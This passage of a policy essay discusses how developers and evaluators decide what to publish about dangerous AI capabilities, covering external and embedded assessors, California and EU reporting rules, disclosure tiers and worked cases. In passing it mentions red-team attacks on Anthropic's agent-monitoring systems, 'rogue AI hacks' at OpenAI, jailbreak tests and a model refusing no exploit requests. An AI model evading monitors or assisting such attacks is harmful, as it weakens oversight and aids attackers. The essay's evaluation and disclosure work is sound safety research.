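Net gain in days = (days returned later × value of a later day) − 1

He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would return about half a day later, though he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 plausible. He also thought a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study the real dangers. On those figures, the gains and losses cancel out (0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0). He expected the value of a day for policy to double several times. If a later day is worth four times as much as one today, the net gain is one day (0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1).

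This reasoning is weaker for unreleased models in 2026. If the period of very powerful AI has already begun, a later day may be worth no more than today, and the formula gives 0.5 × 1 − 1, a loss of half a day. Christiano's claim that insiders already know the capabilities also fails when the model is secret, since neither the public nor a rival's researchers can query it. A published result may give those researchers valuable information.

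His argument is still persuasive for general results, such as what kind of task a model can do and how reliably. The people who would most use the information, such as governments and defenders, know even less about internal models than about public ones, which they can at least try for themselves. Rivals learn relatively little from a headline if they are about to reach the same ability anyway, as OpenAI was in April. The argument doesn't justify publishing training methods. It doesn't justify publishing working attacks either, because he didn't take help to criminals into account.

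### Letting outsiders check without telling everyone

Besides staying silent about a finding or publishing it, a developer can give a few outsiders access to the model. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, and published an independent measurement of it.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can send requests and read the replies, and the developer tells them very little about the model. The middle level adds substantial information about the model and a limited view of its internal calculations. The highest includes full access to the model's internals and the chance to train it further. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but also makes a leak more harmful. An evaluator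 with a version of the model that never refuses could misuse it, and one who works for several companies could carry knowledge between them.

Evaluators often get days rather than weeks to test a model. Two groups, including AISI, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that short gives only modest reassurance if it finds nothing.

Evaluators who only query a model still can't see how its developer uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing assessors inside the company, with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. Nuclear power and banking already use on-site inspectors. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR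 and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in OpenAI had disclosed.

The assessors who visited OpenAI could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their visit was therefore a limited check on OpenAI's account, though better than none. Since then, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting assessors, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement.

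How much the public learns depends on the terms agreed between the assessors and the developer. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unflattering results, and the assessors would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. SecureBio has a similar rule, which works only if the assessors can risk damaging their relationship with the company.

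Developers can also report to a government. Delaney and colleagues suggest dividing such reports in two. Evidence about whether a model might misbehave on its own is suitable for a public summary. Evidence about what an employee could do with the model, including scores on biological and hacking tests and comparisons with public models, would go to regulators in confidence. Dangerous capability findings about internal models would mostly fall in the confidential part. The division makes sense because employees can already use the model, often without safeguards, and a published account of its most dangerous abilities could guide any who wanted to misuse it.

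### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. Under Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers file these summaries in confidence. According to a bill summary on Plural Policy, a legislation-tracking site, the filings are exempt from the state's public records law.

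The state therefore learns only a little that the public doesn't. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. The law does not say which changes to a model require an update between reports. Mythos Preview was publicly announced six weeks after its first internal use, so for a similar model, the whole time between first use and announcement could fall between two quarterly summaries.

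It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). The EU's Code of Practice, which spells out how signatories can comply with the Act, is somewhat clearer. It counts a company's internal use of its own model as use, and requires protection against theft by insiders or by the model itself. Signatories must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and how they secure it. But Kwon and Casper explain that the detailed reports are due when a model reaches the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly have the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

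| Rules | Duties that can cover internal models | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published plan; confidential summaries, usually every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California, plus registration of developers | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | General safety framework; detailed report once the model reaches the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

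None of these is mainly a duty to disclose capability findings. A company could discover that an internal model is far better at hacking than any public one, describe the risk in a paragraph of its next summary, and meet its main obligation in California.

The rules are still developing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. After its July disclosure, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reports that the law had not covered the incident and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026) described choices California still had to make in carrying out the law.

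American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. If auditors see the results behind a developer's claims, the audits could fill part of the gap Kwon and Casper found in California, though a yearly audit is slow compared with the pace of new models.

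### What ends the exception

The exception ends when the developer releases the model, someone steals it, or a rival offers an equivalent one, and the developer controls only the first of these.

For an unreleased model, P₀ (the chance that a harmful actor gets the finding without publication) depends mainly on theft and rivals:

P₀ = 1 − (1 − chance of theft or leak) × (1 − chance of an equal public model)

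Suppose that over the next 90 days the chance of a theft or leak is 5% and the chance that a rival releases an equal model is 30%. P₀ is then about 34%. Perfect security would lower it only to 30%, so the holder should worry more about other companies' plans than about its own security. This assumes that outsiders would find the capability as soon as they had an equal model, which is reasonable for a headline but too pessimistic for a result that took months of work.

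Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By June, GPT-5.5, which had safeguards, had already matched the April version of Mythos Preview. A finding can therefore lose its protection in stages, first when a comparable model with safeguards appears and then when one without them does.

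Findings about a shelved model don't stay safe forever either. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 models, so someone with a finding about GPT-6.1 Astra would have to check whether the newer models can do the same thing.

Theft is less likely, and Delaney and colleagues think that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than those of a model on sale. But the developer would have no more control over a stolen copy than over an open-weight model. Someone might also gain access without taking the weights, as an online group reportedly did with Mythos Preview, but then the developer can shut them out. The holder of a finding will read about a release or a rival's model in the news, but may not hear of a theft until somebody has used the stolen model.

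## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

Most findings have several parts, and the holder has to decide separately whether to publish each one. For example, any customer might discover the main result in an afternoon, while the method took months to build and confirming the result required a laboratory. For any part withheld, the holder also has to choose who else should know and when to review the decision.

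### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, proposed three tiers in March 2025 for reporting biological safety evaluations.

The first tier is public and includes the research question, the general field of biology, the broad method, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, the main results and the study's limitations. The Forum also wants benchmark reports to show one example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.

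The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. They would receive the full threat model, detailed methods and interpretation of the results, and information about "model enhancements", the Forum's term for scaffolds, extra training and similar forms of elicitation.

The third tier is private and covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Only those who need the information to act, such as the model's developer or a national security agency, would receive it.

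The headline of a finding therefore belongs in the first tier. The method belongs mostly in the second, as does confirmation, which is part of the detailed interpretation. The Forum doesn't assign a tier to the model's outputs, but it puts hazardous example tasks in the second or third, and hazardous answers presumably belong there too.

Eight of the eighteen items can change tier depending on the result. For example, the names of tested models are normally public, but the Forum would withhold a name if the results showed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk.

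The Forum partly accepts the rediscovery argument. It says evaluators should name a model that is already public, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside security experts can then work on the problem. But its rule against publishing that a particular model has a dangerous weakness makes no exception for public models, so the two instructions conflict when a public model has such a weakness. A reasonable way to settle the conflict is to name the model if ordinary use would reveal the weakness, and to withhold the name if finding it took more effort than most outsiders would make.

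The Forum would allow a specific vulnerability to circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time, for which it suggests 12 months. A time limit keeps a restriction from becoming permanent through neglect, but a year is too long for weaknesses that outsiders may rediscover much sooner. It is too short for weaknesses in open-weight models, which remain usable after a year because nobody can fix the copies. A year therefore works better as a deadline for review than as an automatic release date.

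Experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish model enhancements. Many wanted them published, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the first tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators could publish the number of hours they spent, or general principles such as giving the model tools, and keep the details within trusted networks. The number of hours helps readers judge how much work an outsider would need to do to get the same result. An attacker could use it for the same purpose, but it is far less useful to them than the code.

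Some experts also told the Forum that evaluators should disclose more in every category when they claim a model can't do something dangerous. Evaluators who found no dangerous capability have less to keep secret, and outsiders need the details to judge whether the test was good enough to find one. The argument for disclosure is weaker for a private scaffold that outperforms public ones, because an attacker could use it on the next model.

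### Who decides, and who has to justify the decision

The Forum sorts information into tiers but doesn't say who should do the sorting. Two later proposals do.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, sets out two forms for researchers to fill in. The first takes under 30 minutes and goes to the organisation's leaders with the project proposal. It covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, and what good it might do. The second takes about an hour, and researchers complete it within eight weeks of starting. It covers in more detail how novel and accessible the information is. Researchers fill in both forms again at the end, before publication.

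The researchers also score likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a risk group. A low-risk project goes ahead without restrictions. At intermediate risk, the researchers publish the results without hazardous parts such as the methods or sensitive data. At high risk, they share results only with people who need them, and at critical risk they don't do the research. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls in the intermediate group.

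Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is crude for unlikely disasters, since it gives the same score to a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. For an event that would kill a million people, those chances mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for such events, which usually include the disasters that the worst biological capability findings could lead to.

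The centre's leaders make the final decision. They can convene a panel that includes outside experts, but it only advises them.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure that gives outsiders more power. A committee decides on each restriction, and it must include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and normally an outside expert in the subject. Its members sign a form with five parts:

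1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how plausible and how serious the harm is
3. whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
4. the level of disclosure chosen
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the members' names. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's membership or the restriction's continuation past its review date. A challenge leads to a second review by a new committee, and at least half of its members must have taken no part in the original decision.

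| | Frontier Model Forum | RAND | Navaie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biological evaluations of AI | Biosecurity research | AI safety research |
| Who decides | Not specified | The organisation's leaders | A committee with an outside member |
| What the public learns | First-tier information | Possibly anonymous summaries or statistics | A log entry for each restriction |
| Later review | After a fix or, say, 12 months | At the end of the project | On a date or condition set in advance |
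| Outside appeal | None | None | To a new committee |

The three proposals also differ over whether publishing or withholding has to be justified. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe, so the person who wants to publish has to justify it. Navaie's procedure requires the justification from the person who wants to withhold. That rule suits a headline about a public model, where secrecy protects little. For a confirmed laboratory result, the Forum's rule is suitable because nobody can take back a mistaken publication.

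Navaie's five parts don't include an estimate of how soon outsiders could find the same thing. A committee deciding on a capability finding should add one, with the evidence for it. Attackers can learn from an entry in the public log reading "biology, method withheld" that there is something to look for. For the most sensitive findings, the committee could publish only the number of restrictions in force and let an outside reviewer see the entries.

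### Four worked decisions

The decisions below apply the Forum's tiers to four invented findings. The Forum wrote the tiers for biology, so using them for hacking is an extension.

| Finding | Published | Told privately | Review date | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking score for a public model, ordinary tools | Score, model version, tools, budget, attempts and safeguards | Maintainers of any software with unfixed flaws | 90 days, for the flaws only | Users install the fix |
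| Same model, costly private scaffold | Both scores and the hours spent | The developer and government testers | About 7 months | A public scaffold or a newer model does as well |
| Laboratory-confirmed biology result, public model | That novices gained, and roughly how much | The developer, the responsible agency and other developers | 6 months | Safeguards hold in repeated outside tests, or free models become reliable |
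| Any result on an internal model | The kind of task and how reliably the model does it | Outside assessors, regulators and defenders | 30 days | Release, theft or an equal rival model |

Suppose an evaluator tests a publicly sold model with a standard scaffold, and it completes 2 of 10 simulated attacks on a company network. AISI estimated that a run with Claude Opus costs $85, and at that price anyone could repeat the test for $850. Withholding the score would hardly slow an attacker down, and publishing it gives companies a reason to update their systems. The evaluator should publish enough for others to repeat the test, including whether the safeguards were on, but can withhold private test tasks. If the model also found real flaws in software that people use, the evaluator should report them to the maintainers.

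Now suppose four people spend three months building a scaffold that raises the same model's score to 7 of 10 and triples the length of the tasks it can finish. The evaluator should publish both scores, because publishing only the lower one would reassure readers about a model that the evaluator knows to be more dangerous. Attackers will learn from the higher score that the effort is worthwhile, but they already know that scaffolds help. The evaluator should not publish the code and prompts, which would save an attacker a year of skilled work.

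At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, tripling the task length equals about seven months of model progress (4.7 × log₂ 3), so the evaluator should review the restriction after about seven months. The evaluator should then rerun the test with the best public scaffold and the newest models. If the private scaffold no longer adds much, there is little reason to keep it private. If it improves new models as much as it improved the old one, the evaluator should renew the restriction for another fixed period. In the meantime, the evaluator can run the scaffold for government testers and the developer without sharing the code.

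In the third case, a laboratory trial finds that novices with a particular public model finish a set of tasks three times as often as novices with only the internet. The evaluator should publish the fact that novices gained, the approximate size of the gain and the general date of the models. It should withhold the model's name, the tasks it helped with most and the participants' conversations with it. This departs from the Forum's advice to name public models. Naming the model would save an attacker months of laboratory work learning which model to trust, and the evaluator can privately contact the experts who might reduce the risk.

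Keeping this secret takes planning, because every participant knows which model they used and how well they did, and only the totals are hidden from them. The evaluator should agree on confidentiality with participants before recruiting them and avoid naming the models in public descriptions of the trial. RAND's first form is useful here because researchers fill it in before the project begins.

For a model behind an API, the restriction can end once the developer has strengthened the safeguards and outside testers find that they hold. One successful test isn't enough, because SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal test change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should check every six months whether freely available models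 have become so reliable that knowing which one to trust saves little work. Until they have, the evaluator should renew the restriction, even after the Forum's 12 months have passed.

For an internal model, the developer should describe in general terms what kind of task the model can do and how reliably, so that defenders have some warning. It should keep the model's outputs and training methods private. Outside assessors can check the claim, and regulators and the companies most at risk can receive more detail. Even thirty days between reviews can be too long, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in less time, so the developer should also review the decision whenever a rival releases a major model.

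When outsiders get an equally capable model, the finding becomes like one of the other three kinds, and the holder must decide again. The holder can publish a score obtained with ordinary tools immediately but should keep a confirmed biology result restricted. Developers should prepare these decisions in advance, because they won't know when a rival plans a release.

### What the US government published about GLM-5.2

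CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, faced the first of these cases with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the model became available to download (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains a good deal of information that an attacker might find useful. It says that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The assessment also reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten requests to build such attacks, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail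 than the American models tested.

Publishing CAISI's evaluation gave attackers little help, since they could already try the model themselves. The comparison with closed models helped companies and officials who needed to know how quickly hacking ability was spreading. CAISI also described its tools and budgets in enough detail for others to judge the hacking scores. It used a standard scaffold and allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task, so a determined group could probably get better results from the model.

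CAISI did not publish the questions in its private tests, including the biology questions and the 30 malicious hacking requests. It tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported how the most effective one performed, but did not name it.

The biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The published assessment therefore shows that GLM-5.2 will discuss sensitive biology, but omits the most sensitive part of a biology finding, which is confirmation that the answers are right. The omission also makes the assessment less useful to defenders, because a model that answers freely but is usually wrong is much less dangerous than one that is usually right.

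CAISI did not test versions of the model with the refusals removed, and it acknowledged that its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It labelled four of its tests as private without giving reasons or saying when it might release them. Navaie's log entry would have covered both the reasons and the timing in a few lines per test.

### Trusted networks that do not work

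Around the same time, the Trump administration reportedly moved to close this channel by telling CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hsiao (2026), *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research.

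The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared more than five weeks after those reports, so if there was an order, it did not stop everything. By November, the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and no new publications, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics quoted in the article worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry.

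The second tier also depends on recipients who can act on what they learn. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK's AISI would not get access to test the two companies' new models. If the reports are right, AISI can't check a finding about those models before their release, whatever others tell it. A holder who writes "share with trusted networks" should therefore list the recipients by name and find out what each can do. If none of them can test the claim, warn the people at risk or fix the problem, sharing the finding has the same effect as keeping it secret.

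Telling more people also increases the risk of a leak. One of RAND's experts pointed out that it is very hard to control where information goes once the government has it, even if it is shared only with officials who need to know. For the confirmed biology result, it may be safer to tell the government that a named model needs stronger safeguards and show the full data only to one or two government specialists.

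### Secrecy that hides a weak evaluation

The holder of a finding may call a detail dangerous when it would show that the test was poor. Companies are more tempted to do this because they have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for not explaining why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its "High" danger level, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' tests underestimated what their models could do, and that outsiders could not tell by how much. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation,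 the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman acknowledged choosing the worst examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the elicitation methods, human scores for comparison and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

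Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria. At least one report fully or partly met each of 16, and none met the other seven. All three reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would have proved the conclusion wrong.

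Some of the missing information could not have helped anyone cause harm. Google DeepMind did not compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts, although expert scores were already published in other papers. Reed and colleagues made the comparison and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that did not show up on the easier version.

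These reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The comparison is still a good guide to what withholding too much looks like from outside. A report deserves suspicion if it omits harmless facts, such as how many people took part or what score would have counted as dangerous, if it gives no reason for an omission, or if it describes reassuring results in detail and worrying ones in a sentence. Elicitation details are a harder case, because attackers could use some of them. A developer with a real safety reason to withhold them can have an independent body check them and report publicly whether the test was good enough.

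Whole evaluations can also go unreported. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators whether they tested earlier versions of a model and left out the results. It also asks for a timeline of who received which results. If the test plan must stay private, it suggests publishing a hash of the plan, as Anthropic did with its unpublished flaw reports.

Sometimes an organisation withholds even its procedure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models in August but had not released it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit. Parts of such a framework may be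 sensitive, but disclosing its existence, its purpose and the duties of the people who run it is unlikely to help an attacker. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the government is withholding the right findings.

### Restrictions that nobody reviews

Restrictions tend to last longer than the reasons for them, because an official may be blamed for releasing a finding too early but rarely hears complaints about keeping it secret for years. If there is a log of restrictions, the signs are easy to find. They include restrictions with no end date, restrictions past their end date, and findings kept secret after someone else has published the same thing. The lack of a log is also a bad sign.

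RAND's framework recommends keeping internal logs of decisions and the reasons for them, and suggests that institutions consider publishing summaries or totals. The most useful figure to publish would be the share of restrictions past their review date. An organisation with thirty of its forty restrictions overdue for review is keeping most of that information secret by default.

The holder should also decide in advance what happens if nobody does the review. A restriction on a hacking method should lapse, because outsiders will probably have found the method by then. A restriction on a confirmed biology result about an open-weight model should continue, and the missed review should go to somebody more senior.

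### Examples that give away the rest

An example question helps readers judge a test better than any description, which is why both the Forum and McCaslin and colleagues ask for one. But examples are hard to redact because the remaining details can reveal what was removed. If the biscuit testers printed one of Wren's tasks with the biscuit's name blacked out, but left in its weight, its sugar content and the order of its ingredients, anyone could find the name on a supermarket website.

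Before publishing a redacted example, the holder should ask a specialist who hasn't seen the original, and a capable model running on the holder's own computers, to fill in the gaps. If either succeeds, the redaction has failed. The holder should also compare the example with earlier drafts, talks and papers by the same team, since a detail removed from the example may appear there.

Published examples also add up over successive releases. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a developer published a different question from such a set with each new model, a third of the set would be public after eleven releases. The developer can avoid this by using the same example every time. For the most hazardous subjects, whoever holds the questions can write a new one of the same form and difficulty about something harmless, and tell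 readers that it is a substitute.

### When several groups hold the same finding

Other groups may hold the same finding, and any one of them can publish it, so whether it stays secret depends on the least cautious group. Suppose five groups hold a finding that should stay secret, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten groups, it is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even if every group is careful and means well.

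The usual remedy is for the groups to find one another and decide together. A group that suspects others have the same finding can ask the model's developer, who is likely to hear from several of them, to put them in touch. They can then agree on what to withhold, who will tell the developer, and a date when any of them may publish. A majority vote is better than requiring everyone to agree. If each of five groups independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless publication, requiring unanimity would block it 41% of the time. A majority vote would block it less than 1% of the time, because three groups would have to make the same mistake.

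The groups won't be fully independent, because they have read the same papers and probably share the same worries. But discussion should catch some mistakes, such as one group not knowing that a fix is weeks away.

If five groups have made the same finding independently, they should raise their estimate of how likely others are to rediscover it and set an earlier review date. If all five learned it from one confidential report, the number of groups that know makes a leak more likely but isn't evidence of how easy the finding is to make.
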